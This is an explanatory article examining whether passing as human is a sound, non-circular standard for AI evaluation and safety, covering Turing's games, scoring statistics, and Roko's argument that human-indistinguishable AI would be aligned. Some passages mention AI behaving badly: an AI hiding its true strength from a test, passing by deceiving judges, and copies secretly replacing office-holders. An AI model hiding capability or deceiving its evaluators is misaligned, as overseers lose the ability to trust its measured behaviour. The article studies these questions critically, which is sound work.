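# Passing as Human as a Standard for AI Evaluation and Safety, and Whether It Is Circular

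## How the imitation game works and where it might be circular

The imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a hidden machine from a hidden human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. Researchers have since tried it on systems ranging from scripted chatbots to large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals), counting how often judges mistake the machine for the person. Some writers propose the game, or a much stricter test based on it, as a safety standard, reasoning that if nobody can tell an AI from a human, the AI should be about as safe as a human. Critics answer that such a standard is circular, meaning that it assumes its conclusion. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the details of the game.

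### Turing's versions of 1950 and 1952

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game played only by people. A man and a woman sit apart from a judge (Turing's word is "interrogator"), who knows them only as X and Y. The judge questions both and then says which is the man. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing thinks her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the woman does not help, because the man can type the same thing.

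A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the judge will be wrong as often as before. Some commentators conclude that the machine has to impersonate a woman. Jack Copeland, introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this unlikely because a man plays the woman's part later in Turing's paper. On his reading, the purpose of the man-woman game is to set the score the machine has to match. If men fool judges in 3 rounds out of 10, a machine that also fools them in 3 out of 10 has done as well as Turing asked. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, adopted Copeland's scoring and ran both games to compare them.

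The judge and the hidden parties communicate by teleprinter, a pair of typewriters joined by wire, so that voices don't help the judge. Turing wanted to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones, and he saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin. The judge can still raise almost any subject. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, a hidden party declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, then takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing says that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose a man who tried to pass as a machine.

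Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The machine would therefore fool the judge at least 30% of the time. People remember this figure from the paper, but it was a prediction, not a pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the duration as adjustable settings that Turing fixed for his prediction but left open in the test. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Who are you?*. In 2014, however, the organisers of one event announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after fooling 33% of the judges. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the organisers had treated Turing's prediction as a pass mark.

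Turing changed the set-up in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, which the Third Programme broadcast in January 1952 as *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* A jury replaces the single judge and questions many witnesses, one at a time, some of whom really are men. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quotes Turing's reason for including real men, which is that jurors could otherwise answer "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. The jurors should not be experts on machines, and the machine must fool a considerable proportion of them to pass, though Turing gave no figure in the discussion.

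The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, adds that Turing let the jury ask anything and allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. On the radio, he predicted that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, a much longer forecast than the one in his paper. The two forecasts need not conflict, since the paper's forecast only required keeping a judge's accuracy to 70% after five minutes of questioning, which is far easier.

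### Two witnesses or one

Most later experiments use either a three-party or a two-party format. In the three-party form, the judge questions a human and a machine and then decides which is the human. The usual score is the win rate, the share of rounds in which the judge picks the machine as the human. A judge who guesses will produce a win rate of 50%. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a randomised, controlled experiment of this kind and considered it likely to be harder on the machine than the two-party form. One reason is that the judge can compare the machine's answers with a real person's. But Temtsin and colleagues point out that if a judge has five minutes for two witnesses, each witness faces less questioning.

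In the two-party form, the judge talks to one witness and says "human" or "machine". Jones and Bergen had used it in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), where the machine witnesses were two OpenAI models and ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s that imitates a psychotherapist. Two-party scores are harder to interpret because judges differ in how suspicious they are. A judge who always says "machine" will catch every machine, and the failure to distinguish machines from people is apparent only from the rounds with human witnesses. The three-party form addresses this problem by making the judge choose between two witnesses, exactly one of whom is human. In Shieber's view, the jury's repeated trials and the side-by-side comparison both serve to force a real choice.

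Experimenters also vary what the human players are trying to do. In Turing's game the human witness helps the judge. In "Human or Not?", an online game that about 1.5 million people played, the two parties judged each other, and a person could pretend to be a bot to mislead their partner. Wellyanto and colleagues require the machine to pass as one named individual to a judge who knows that person. They compare the machine with a friend who attempts the same impersonation, so a human impostor sets the benchmark, much as the man did in Turing's original game.

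### What the organiser knows

Whatever the format, a test like this needs a true answer known to the organiser, a verdict from the judge, and a rule for turning verdicts into a pass. In a three-party round, for example, the organiser connects the machine to channel X and writes that down. The judge, who cannot see the note, decides that X is the human. The organiser compares the verdict with the note and records an error. After a hundred rounds, the organiser counts the errors and uses the rule to determine whether there are enough for the machine to pass.

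The rule for passing can decide the outcome by itself, though people often overlook it and argue about the judges. Suppose judges pick the machine as the human in 80 rounds out of 100. The machine passes if the rule requires a win rate of at least 50%, but fails if the rule requires indistinguishability, meaning that a given judge, under given limits, can do no better than chance at telling the machine from the human. These judges must be responding to some difference between the two and usually labeling them the wrong way round, since reversing their verdicts would make them right 80% of the time.

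In two-party tests, too, the verdict depends on the benchmark. Wellyanto and colleagues report that Jones and Bergen's best GPT-4 prompt in an early study passed in 49.7% of games. That looks like a near miss against a 50% mark but a clear failure against the 66% that human witnesses achieved.

The organiser notes which channel leads to a computer, so whether a judge is right doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what is human. This answers the crudest charge of circularity, that for the purposes of the test, being human is nothing more than being called human by a judge. A machine does well only when judges make mistakes, and they can be mistaken only if there is a fact independent of their verdicts. If their verdicts settled the facts, no judge could err and no machine could pass. Turing relied on there being such a fact when he imagined compiling statistics on how often judges made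 the "right identification".

The step from playing well to thinking avoids circularity for a similar reason. If Turing had defined thinking as success in the game, "it plays well, so it thinks" would be circular, but Copeland finds no evidence that he did. Turing offered a criterion, and he said on the radio that he did not want to give a definition. He also allowed that a machine might think in a way very unlike a man's and so lose the game, which would be impossible if thinking meant winning. Many philosophers believe the inference from playing well to thinking is wrong, and they may be right, but that would not make it circular.

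### Where circularity could still enter

Knowing the true answer does not guarantee that the judges are competent. If they do no better than guessing, the machine may be extremely close to a human, or the judges may have been rushed, bored, or unsure what to ask, and the tally of verdicts could look the same in either case. Anyone who reads the result as a fact about the machine must already believe that these judges would have noticed a difference if there had been one. A critic can say that the conclusion depends mostly on this belief. Jones and Bergen's use of ELIZA as a baseline gives some check on the judges, since ELIZA certainly differs from a person.

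The safety proposals face a different complaint, that the standard already includes the safe behaviour (or at least the human behaviour) that a pass is supposed to establish. *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a strong-form Turing test, which an AI passes only if no detector within a very large computing budget can statistically tell it from the particular human it copies. "Aligned" means, roughly, that an AI acts as people would want it to. In the discussion under the post, its author says that an AI does not meet the criterion if it departs from its human's behaviour in even one circumstance, watched or unwatched. By that rule, if an AI behaves well for a year and then does something its human would never have done, it had not met the criterion during that year either. One commenter replied that this comes down to saying "aligned AI = aligned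 AI". The author disagreed, because a human might also do terrible things if given the chance, and the copy only has to do them with the same probability.

The game also depends on what judges take "human" to mean. The organiser knows which witness is the person, but the judge has to vote based on some idea of how people write. Shieber, in his analysis of the test, defines "sensible" verbal behaviour as whatever criterion of human indistinguishability the judge is verifying. On that account, a machine could pass by matching the judges' idea of a person, even if that idea is a poor one. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that Eugene Goostman's persona, a foreign child, may have made the jury more forgiving of its limits. Turing thought it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" by a Gallup poll, but a critic can answer that his game polls the judges on the meaning of "human" instead.

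### Measuring a system and certifying it

How much these charges matter depends on what a pass is used for. As a measurement, it is a record of how often judges recruited in a particular way picked the machine as the human after five minutes of text. That record can be accurate even if the judges were poor, provided that nobody presents it as a fact about better ones. Someone who uses a pass to certify safety is making a claim about how the system will behave later, when no judge is asking questions and it may have tools, money or authority that it never had in the test.

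Turing designed his game for the more modest job of testing thinking. He lets the witnesses brag as much as they like about their charms, strength or heroism, but the judge "cannot demand practical demonstrations". This makes sense if the aim is to keep physical ability out of the test. But someone who wants to know whether a system is honest or restrained needs practical demonstrations, because such qualities are easy to claim in text.

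*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) describes a machine as behaviourally aligned if it behaves indistinguishably from a human. Moral behaviour is part of behaviour, so on this view value alignment (getting an AI to act on the right values) is a special case that a "Moral Turing Test" can check. This reasoning holds if the machine is indistinguishable from a human in everything it does. But real judges see only a sample, usually a few minutes of typing, and a match in that sample doesn't guarantee a match in the rest of the machine's behaviour, which certifying it as aligned would require.

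A commenter in the LessWrong discussion raised the same difficulty in a different way, arguing that a test is something you do before it matters, as when a bank screens applicants for trustworthiness. If a new teller passes the screening and then empties the vault, it doesn't help to say that the teller failed after all. The original poster answered that nobody "does" the strong-form test, because it is a mathematical criterion, like a building's centre of mass, that an AI either satisfies or doesn't. That is a fair defence of the concept, but whoever has to approve a system still needs a check that ends before the system goes to work.

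Temtsin and colleagues suggest treating success in the game as a "red flag" that a chatbot has the skills to exploit the people it talks to. The rules give this reading some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a machine that refused on moral grounds to lie would lose as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine. A pass therefore partly measures how well a system pretends, and anyone who cites one as evidence of safety has to explain why that skill is reassuring.

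## The case for indistinguishability as a measure

The best defences of the Turing test start from the point that a machine cannot pass as a person in an open-ended conversation unless it can hold one. They treat a pass as evidence about what the machine can do, and leave aside whether it is honest or safe. The test's defenders disagree about how much a few minutes of typed conversation can establish, and about whether anyone should run the test at all.

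### Shieber's interactive proof

Shieber, a computer scientist, explains the philosophical dispute over the Turing test by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. A boy can fake a cold to get out of school because coughing is only a symptom of a hidden cause. Nobody can fake fluent Italian for an hour, because being fluent just means being able to speak that way. Philosophers who reject the test think intelligence is like a cold, while those who accept it think intelligence is like fluency. Anyone who wants to use the test as a safety standard has to decide whether safety is more like a cold or more like fluency.

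He breaks the case for the test into two premises. The first is that a machine that passes gives sensible replies to whatever the judge typed, and the second is that a machine that gives sensible replies is intelligent. The second premise fails as it stands, because a monkey at a typewriter has a tiny chance of typing good answers for five minutes, and nobody would call the monkey intelligent. So the premise has to concern a general capacity to reply sensibly, whatever the judge asks. But that makes the first premise harder to support, because the judge sees only a few of the conversations that the capacity has to cover.

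Shieber's solution is the interactive proof, which the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. One party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, by answering unpredictable challenges, with a small chance of error that the verifier can calculate. In his example, the prover claims that no relabelling of the dots would turn one huge network of dots and lines into another. The verifier can't check this herself, so she secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it came from. A capable prover can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same apart from their labels, the scrambled copy matches both and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten rounds.

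The forced choice serves the same purpose in the imitation game as the coin toss. It fixes a useless judge's score at 50%. If a judge were asked only whether a conversation was good enough for a human, she could apply any standard, and nobody could say what score a useless judge would get. Shieber also warns that people could game the test without a forced choice.

He uses a dartboard analogy to infer a general capacity from a few conversations. If someone throws 100 darts at random at a black board with one red region and 75 land in the red, they can be fairly confident that red covers more than half the board. He counts a machine as having the capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. If k conversations are drawn at random, the probability that a machine without the capacity replies sensibly in at least 75% of them is less than e^(−k/16), or about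 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

The weak point is the assumption that questions are drawn at random, since judges ask whatever occurs to them. Shieber notes that a judge who bases each new test on what she noticed in the last one can, in theory, make far fewer errors than random sampling would. That seems right for a judge who is looking for faults, but if a bored judge asks only about the weather, her verdict covers only small talk.

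### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a harder case than the monkey. His imaginary machine stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type at any point in a conversation of up to an hour, and each reply is the one his fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. The machine has a general capacity for hour-long conversation, yet it seems no more intelligent than the teleprinter, since it only passes on Aunt Bertha's replies. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system processes information internally, so two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, even if only one of them is intelligent.

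Shieber concedes that such a machine is logically possible, then works out how big it would have to be. The table needs an entry for every possible conversation, and each extra bit of text doubles the number of conversations. He limits the table's size to a deliberately generous estimate of how much information the universe can hold. One bit in every smallest meaningful volume of space comes to about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table of that size can cover only log₂(10²⁰⁰) bits of text, or roughly 670. English carries about one bit per character, so this is some 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk. Even if he had underestimated the universe's capacity by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table would cover only about 800 words, less than a five-minute conversation.

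So a machine that still replies sensibly to anything after the first minute cannot be looking up whole conversations. It could still combine a smaller stock of stored replies with a general method that needs little computation, and whether such a machine is intelligent is a separate question. Shieber calls the interactive proof an analogy and claims only to have defeated Block's objection, so a better objection remains possible. A later reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processing.

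Block's machine, though, isn't a counterexample for someone who only wants to measure behaviour. It replies for an hour exactly as Aunt Bertha would, so a judge who can't tell them apart has made no mistake about the replies. The objection matters when someone uses the replies to draw conclusions about what produces them.

### Harnad's lifetime and Gonçalves's thought experiment

In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1992) rejects the idea that the test is about fooling people. He asks the reader to imagine a longtime pen-pal they have never met. Nobody would doubt that the pen-pal has a mind, although the letters are the only evidence. If a machine could write such letters for a lifetime, Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to demand more evidence from it than from the person. Indistinguishable performance is then an engineering goal, as flight was, and a machine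 that gets only partway has not met it.

This standard is far stricter than any contest has used, because the machine has to be indistinguishable to any judge, for a lifetime. Harnad dismisses talk of pass percentages as "numerology". He also thinks text leaves out too much. For example, a machine pen-pal couldn't tell you the colour of the flower you enclosed with its birthday letter. He therefore proposes a Total Turing Test, which also covers what people do with their senses and bodies.

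Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, places these tests on a scale. The lowest level is matching people at one task, such as chess. The next two are matching them in everything they can do by text and then in everything they can do in the world. The top two go beyond performance, requiring the same internal workings and finally the same molecules. He also separates two questions that he thinks people confuse. One is whether the machine can do everything humans can do, which is a question for scientists. The other is whether anything about how it does those things reveals that it is a machine, which is the sort of judgement everybody makes in daily life. He thinks that being mistaken for a human half the time settles neither question, and he compares such a result to the Gallup poll that Turing had rejected.

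An advantage of Harnad's standard is that nobody can blame a pass on poor judges, because a pass must cover every judge. But nobody can carry out the test, since it would end only when every judge had spent a lifetime on it. The standard instead defines what experimenters are estimating when they use a limited number of judges for a limited time.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, doubts that Turing's paper proposed a practical test. He reads the imitation game as a thought experiment about what digital computers could do, and its changing versions as concessions to particular critics. He points out that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, treated the test as a definition of the problem they were working on and never considered running one. Practical contests came later, under the influence of Joseph Weizenbaum, who had built ELIZA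 to see whether people would credit it with intelligence.

On this reading, a machine has to pass by learning, so one built specially to pass doesn't qualify. Gonçalves quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that it would be cheating to arrange a machine's lessons so that it grew into a form chosen beforehand, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". Gonçalves also defends using ordinary people as judges. Experts tend to explain away whatever a machine has just managed to do, so they are biased in the opposite direction from the people ELIZA fooled. If he is right that the machine has to learn, a verdict alone can't settle whether it has passed Turing's test, because the verdict doesn't show how the machine was made.

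Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that the test is circular because human conversational competence has no definition except passing the corresponding Turing test. Gonçalves replies that the demand for conversation came from Turing's opponents. Turing had been happy with chess as a first test until Jefferson and Michael Polanyi raised objections in 1949 and dismissed chess as rule-bound. Conversation is therefore a fair standard to use against Jefferson and Polanyi, but it could still be circular even though Turing took it from them. The better answer is still that the organiser has a note of which witness is human.

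### The generalized test

Both men leave the word "indistinguishable" informal. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, give it a definition that works for any two agents, where an agent is any procedure, possibly using randomness, that exchanges messages in turns. In their test of agent A against agent B, a copy of B is the judge. Half the time it talks to another copy of B, and half the time to an A with instructions to imitate B. A passes, at a tolerance of ε, if

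probability that the judge is right ≤ 1/2 + ε.

The distinguishing advantage is how far the judge's success rate is from the 50% expected from guessing, and Mitropolsky and colleagues count it as negative when the judge does worse than guessing. If the advantage can be at most ε = 0.05, for example, the judge may be right in up to 55% of rounds. Turing's game roughly fits this pattern, since humans are both the judges and the ones being imitated.

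The judge doesn't have to be B, however. In what they call the Universal Turing Test, a third agent D tries to tell A from B, and the result holds only for D. They also define a statistical version without a judge, in which A's next message must have almost the same probability distribution as B's for every possible mixture of preceding conversations. This is by far the strongest of the three versions, and they say there is "no good way to test it", because there are infinitely many conversations to check. Using an agent as judge makes the problem manageable, since the judge picks which conversations to try.

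One of their proofs shows that failing the test does not necessarily mean an imitator lacks ability. Suppose every copy of B has the same stored password and asks for it. An imitator that has never met a B will fail at once, however able it is. If the rules let it question a B beforehand, it can ask for the password and then imitate B perfectly. The test therefore measures whether the imitator's behaviour matches B's, and the imitator can fail to match because it lacks a single fact.

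### What a judge's score can prove

Take a round with one witness and one question, to which witnesses reply in one of three ways.

| Reply | Human | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes a joke | 50% | 30% |
| Answers directly | 30% | 40% |
| Refuses to answer | 20% | 30% |

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much two probability distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is half the sum of the gaps between the columns. Here the gaps are 20, 10 and 10 points, so TV is 0.2.

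Now let q be the probability that the judge says "human" when the witness is human, and f the probability that she says "human" when it is a machine. If a fair coin decides which witness she gets, her success rate is

½q + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(q − f).

Mitropolsky and colleagues use the second term, ½(q − f), to estimate the distinguishing advantage. A judge does best by maximizing q − f, which she can do by saying "human" to exactly those replies that humans give more often than the machine does. The maximum of q − f is the total variation distance (TV), so the best possible success rate is 1/2 + TV/2.

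In the table, jokes are the only replies that humans give more often than machines do. A judge who says "human" to a joke and "machine" to anything else has q = 0.5 and f = 0.3, and she is right 60% of the time. No judge can do better from one reply. If she sees both witnesses' replies side by side, the same formula applies to the pair, and with these numbers her best possible accuracy rises slightly, to 60.5%.

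Longer tests raise the ceiling much more. Suppose the judge can ask 25 questions of this kind, and the witness's replies are independent of one another. If she says "human" whenever she counts at least ten jokes, she will be right about 85% of the time, even though the machine and the difference in any single reply haven't changed. A score therefore depends partly on the time limit. It also depends on the choice of questions, since the two columns might be identical for some other question.

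The formula can also be used to infer a minimum TV from a judge's accuracy. If a judge is right 60% of the time, over enough rounds to rule out luck, TV must be at least 0.2. This proves a difference, whatever the judge's ability. A score of 50% doesn't show that the machine resembles a human, because it implies only that TV is at least 0, which is always true. A judge who tosses a coin will average 50% even against a machine that gives the same answer to every question.

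Judges who give nearly everyone the same answer have this problem too, whether they are people or language models. In trials by Mitropolsky and colleagues, Qwen3 32B, acting as the judge, accepted 23 of 25 copies of itself and a smaller model's imitation in 24 of 25 rounds.

The same asymmetry appears in Shieber's example of two networks. A prover who names the right network every time shows that they differ. If he does no better than guessing, the networks may be identical, or he may be bad at comparing them. We can treat a score of 50% as evidence of similarity only if we know what the judge would have scored against a machine that did differ. For example, if an organiser knew that her judges score at least 58% whenever 60% is possible, a score of 50% over enough rounds would rule out a total variation distance of 0.2.

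Establishing indistinguishability takes many rounds. A judge who is right in 50 rounds out of 100 may have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Narrowing that range to two percentage points on either side takes about 2,400 rounds. Failing to find a difference in a small experiment is therefore not enough to claim indistinguishability. The organiser has to choose a tolerance and collect enough rounds to support it.

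### Winning by too much

Mitropolsky and colleagues give a one-sided definition, which limits how often the judge may be right but not how often she may be wrong. If she is right in only 20% of rounds, her success rate is below 1/2 + ε for any tolerance ε, so the machine passes. A two-sided definition requires the success rate to lie between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε.

As in the earlier example of 80 wins in 100 rounds, such a judge has told the two sources apart but mislabelled them. In cryptography, where this notion of indistinguishability comes from, the direction of the error hardly matters, because a programmer can flip the output of an algorithm that is reliably wrong. A human judge doesn't know she is wrong, so she can't flip her verdicts, and the machine has deceived her. But the organiser can compare her verdicts with the true answers and see that the two sources differ.

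*The Meta-Turing Test* (Walsh, 2022), which proposes that humans and machines judge one another, contains rules on both sides of this line. Walsh considers Turing's 30% too low a bar and says that a machine should ultimately be impossible to tell from a human. He sets the pass mark for the three-party game at 50%, which fits that aim if it means close to 50%. In the two-party game, a machine passes when no human judge identifies it as a machine. Real people don't meet that standard. In the early GPT-4 study described above, judges accepted human witnesses 66% of the time. If they accepted a machine every time, q would be 0.66 and f would be 1. The judges would be right in only 33% of rounds, but the machine would still be distinguishable from a human because they accepted it more often than they accepted real people.

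The right criterion depends on what the organiser wants to know. A website operator trying to keep bots out only needs to know whether the judges catch them, so the one-sided version is enough. Somebody who claims that a machine behaves as people do needs the two-sided version. Mitropolsky and colleagues' statistical definition is automatically two-sided, since a distance between distributions cannot be negative.

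### Relative to a judge, a time limit and a population

It would be convenient if passes could be chained. A developer might hope that if a new model passes for an old one, and the old one passes for a human, then the new one passes for a human as well. With the statistical definition this works and the tolerances simply add up. With a real judge D, Mitropolsky and colleagues prove a weaker result that needs further assumptions. If D's advantage is at most α in telling A from B and at most β in telling B from C, then in telling A from C it is at most

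½(1/ζ − 1) + α/ζ + β,

where ζ is the probability that D questions a witness in the same way in both tests. When α and β are 0.05 and ζ is 0.99, D could be right about 60.6% of the time in telling A from C, although neither of the original tests allowed more than 55%. When ζ is one half, the bound exceeds 50 points and says nothing. And all of this assumes one judge throughout. A pass before one judge can't be joined to a pass before another without some further link between the two judges.

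Even a single pass is weaker evidence for people who weren't there. Shieber points out that an interactive proof convinces only the verifier, because only she knows that her challenges were random and secret. Someone reading the transcript of a successful Turing test can't tell whether the judge stuck to subjects that the machine was ready for. His example is the "cooked demo", which impresses the audience even though the people running it learn nothing from it. Anyone who relies on a published pass is therefore trusting the organiser to have kept the judges and the machine's makers apart, much as readers of a scientific paper trust its experimenters.

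In a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes, Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person might consider a thing intelligent while another, who had worked out the rules of its behaviour, would not.

The defensible version of the view treats indistinguishability as relative to the observer and includes the observer in the result. A complete claim would be something like "judges from this online panel, with five minutes and two witnesses, were right in 51% of 2,400 rounds when the human witnesses came from the same panel". The number may change if the test uses different judges, a different time limit or different reference humans (the people whose behaviour the test uses as its standard). Walsh suggests that once a machine has passed his test there is an argument for never running it again,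 since people can then no longer reliably tell humans from machines. On the relative reading, the first pass only covers one set of judges and one time limit, so the organiser can run the test again with better judges or more time.

A claim of this kind isn't circular, because it doesn't assume that the machine is intelligent or well behaved. It is also much narrower than Harnad's "any judge, for a lifetime", which also covers judges and questions that were not part of the test.

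## The case that an AI indistinguishable from a human would be safe

The basic argument for treating indistinguishability as a safety standard is that people know roughly what to expect from other people. A government minister may be lazy or corrupt, but hardly anyone expects her to wipe out humanity, and a machine that did what she would do in every situation would be no more likely to do so. A five-minute chat can't show that a machine matches a person across so many situations, so the boldest version of the argument starts, as Harnad did, from an ideal test that nobody could run.

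*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, by a LessWrong contributor who writes as Roko, argues that an AI that passes the Turing test would be aligned. AI safety researchers had already been discussing more practical versions of this argument for years, and they mostly worried about AIs that match humans closely but imperfectly.

### The strong-form test

Roko assumes that for every human, H, there is a copy, m(H), that passes the strong-form test described earlier. The detector, which acts as the judge, sees only the information that H and m(H) output. It can be any combination of people and computers that uses a total of no more than 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ of these a second would take about 32,000 years to reach that limit.

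People vary from day to day, so the copy doesn't have to say exactly what H said on a given morning. The detector compares many duplicates of H with many duplicates of m(H) under the same range of conditions. Each duplicate starts out sleepy, slightly tipsy, distracted or in some other ordinary state, then lives through about a year. If H loses her temper in 1 meeting out of 50, m(H) has to lose its temper about as often and over the same sort of thing.

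Roko's argument requires only that such copies be possible, not that anyone run this comparison. Roko defends that assumption by arguing that the brain computes something, that another physical device could compute the same thing, and that no test could then tell the two apart. Brains are noisy, but they must correct most of the noise, because otherwise nobody could follow a long train of thought. One commenter still gave any AI less than a 1% chance of passing, at least without help from an existing superintelligence, because a limit of 10³⁰ operations allows for an enormous range of detectors.

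### Replacing office-holders one at a time

Roko gives two definitions of a friendly (or aligned) AI. Under the weaker one, an AI is friendly if it leads to the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as the current system of human government would. The stronger one is relative to a utility function U, which gives every outcome a score. A friendly AI must score as well as the best possible team of at most 10 billion humans would with about the resources Earth has today.

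To prove that an AI can meet the weaker definition, Roko imagines an organisation chart of the whole planet and replaces the people on it from the top down. Suppose a copy replaces the US president while everyone else stays in place. If the world then tends to turn out differently, the rest of the world has acted as a detector, because anyone who saw the outcome would have evidence about whether the president was the human or the copy. The copy would therefore have failed the strong-form test. But Roko has assumed that the copy passes, so each outcome must be as likely with the copy as with the human.

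The argument then applies to the next person on the chart, and the next, until copies occupy every position with any formal or informal control over the world. Since no replacement changed the probabilities, the final world has the same prospects as the original. Roko adds that nobody would have to lose their job. It would be enough to give the copies the information that office-holders receive and carry out the copies' decisions, for instance with robotic soldiers and police.

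The proof for the stronger definition works the same way, except that it starts from the best possible team for U instead of today's governments. Roko lets this team include any human who could naturally exist, not only people alive now. In response to the worry that even the best human team might not be very good, Roko argues that a team chosen from all possible people would be far better than any in history, and that people who campaign to stop AI are limiting the future to human teams anyway.

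### What the proof gives and what it leaves out

If the premises hold, some possible AI could run the world without making its prospects worse than they would be under people. Anyone who thinks safe advanced AI is impossible in principle must therefore deny that a machine can copy a person. Roko claims that no other proposal guarantees an outcome at least as good as the one we would get without AI.

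That outcome might still be bad, because the current system of government might let a company build a dangerous AI, and faithful copies of today's office-holders would be just as likely to let it happen. A commenter similarly objected that the approach wouldn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Roko accepts that somebody would have to prevent this, but thinks having to enforce the use of a design known to be safe is much better than not knowing of one.

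A bigger limitation is that the proof shows only that a safe AI exists. It doesn't show how to build one, and someone who receives a supposed copy of a person can't run the strong-form test on it. Roko acknowledges this, writing that the assumption "merely makes the claim that sufficiently accurate AI copies of humans exist". Building and checking such copies might need quite different methods.

In the comments, Roko suggests a way to build such an AI. Developers would use an AI that is already slightly better than humans to produce training data, then train a new model on it to imitate a person. They would keep the new model small because, in theory, the smallest model that mimics a human has no room for exotic behaviour. Earlier in the thread, a commenter had pointed out that if the training method could have produced something superhuman, a test wouldn't distinguish a system really limited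 to human ability from one hiding its strength. Another said that a copy of a human may well be possible in theory even if nobody is close to knowing how to make one.

The stronger definition needs even more, because someone must determine who belongs on the best possible team. Many of its members will never have lived, so there would be no records of them to train on. Roko also wants copies to have adjustable "dials" for personality, goals and motives. But once an engineer turns a dial, the machine no longer copies its original, so knowledge of the original becomes a less reliable guide to how the machine will behave.

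The proof also depends on secrecy, among other conditions that are easy to miss. If voters learn that their president is a copy, they may riot even though the copy says just what the president would have said. The world then turns out differently than it would have under the real president, although the copy did nothing to give itself away. Replacing people in secret might avoid this, but ruling openly through robotic police would not.

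Another gap is the limit on the detector's computation. The proof uses the rest of the world as a detector, but the strong form only covers detectors that use up to 10³⁰ operations. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is a rough guess, 8 billion brains would reach that limit in about 35 hours. A copy could therefore pass and still have effects on the world that become noticeable only after a week. Raising the limit to 10³⁵ operations would extend the 35 hours to about 400 years. This is an easy way to close the gap, but it requires assuming better copies.

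### How small differences add up

Even with a larger budget, the proof relies on inferring "there is no difference" from "no detector can find a difference", and it repeats that inference for everyone on the chart. A difference too small to find once may matter after thousands of repetitions.

Call the present world W₀, the world after one replacement W₁, and so on up to Wₙ. Suppose that each replacement changes the probabilities of outcomes by at most ε, measured by total variation distance. As with chained passes, the tolerances add up, so all we know about the whole series is that

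TV(W₀, Wₙ) ≤ TV(W₀, W₁) + … + TV(Wₙ₋₁, Wₙ) ≤ nε.

If ε is 0.001, this limit reaches 1, the largest possible distance, after 1,000 replacements. The guarantee then no longer rules out a final world that has no outcomes in common with the original. Replacing 8 billion people while keeping the limit below 0.01 would require an ε of about 10⁻¹².

The limit is a worst case, and how close the copies come to it depends on the kind of mistake they make. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war that its original would not have started. With 1,000 copies in office, the chance that at least one starts such a war is 63%.

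Mistakes that only shift a vote slightly do much less damage at first. Imagine a referendum in which every human is equally likely to vote yes or no, while every copy votes yes with probability 50.1%. With 1,000 copies voting, yes wins about 52.5% of the time instead of 50%. With a million, it wins nearly 98% of the time. If different copies leaned in different directions, the errors would mostly cancel, but copies that come from the same training process might well lean the same way.

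Comparing each world with the one before it would miss all this because each step is tiny. Detecting a difference of ε can take about 1/ε² observations, or 10²⁴ when ε is 10⁻¹². A limit of 10³⁰ operations leaves a million per observation, far too few to read everything a person says and writes in a year. A planet of copies could therefore each pass the strong-form test and together still produce a very different world. Cryptographers use the same step-by-step reasoning in hybrid arguments, but they require the error at each step to be so small that the total stays negligible.

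A commenter on Roko's post raised a similar objection, pointing out that a sandpile can look stable as you add grains one at a time and then collapse. Roko replied that a thousand piles of sand from the same well-mixed batch will differ slightly, but each will fall within the normal range. Groups of copies should likewise behave like groups of people. This is a good answer if the copies are exact, since groups of them would then fail in the same ways, and as often, as groups of people in the same circumstances. But if every copy differs from a human in the same small way, all the groups could fail, just as all the piles would slump if every grain were slightly too round.

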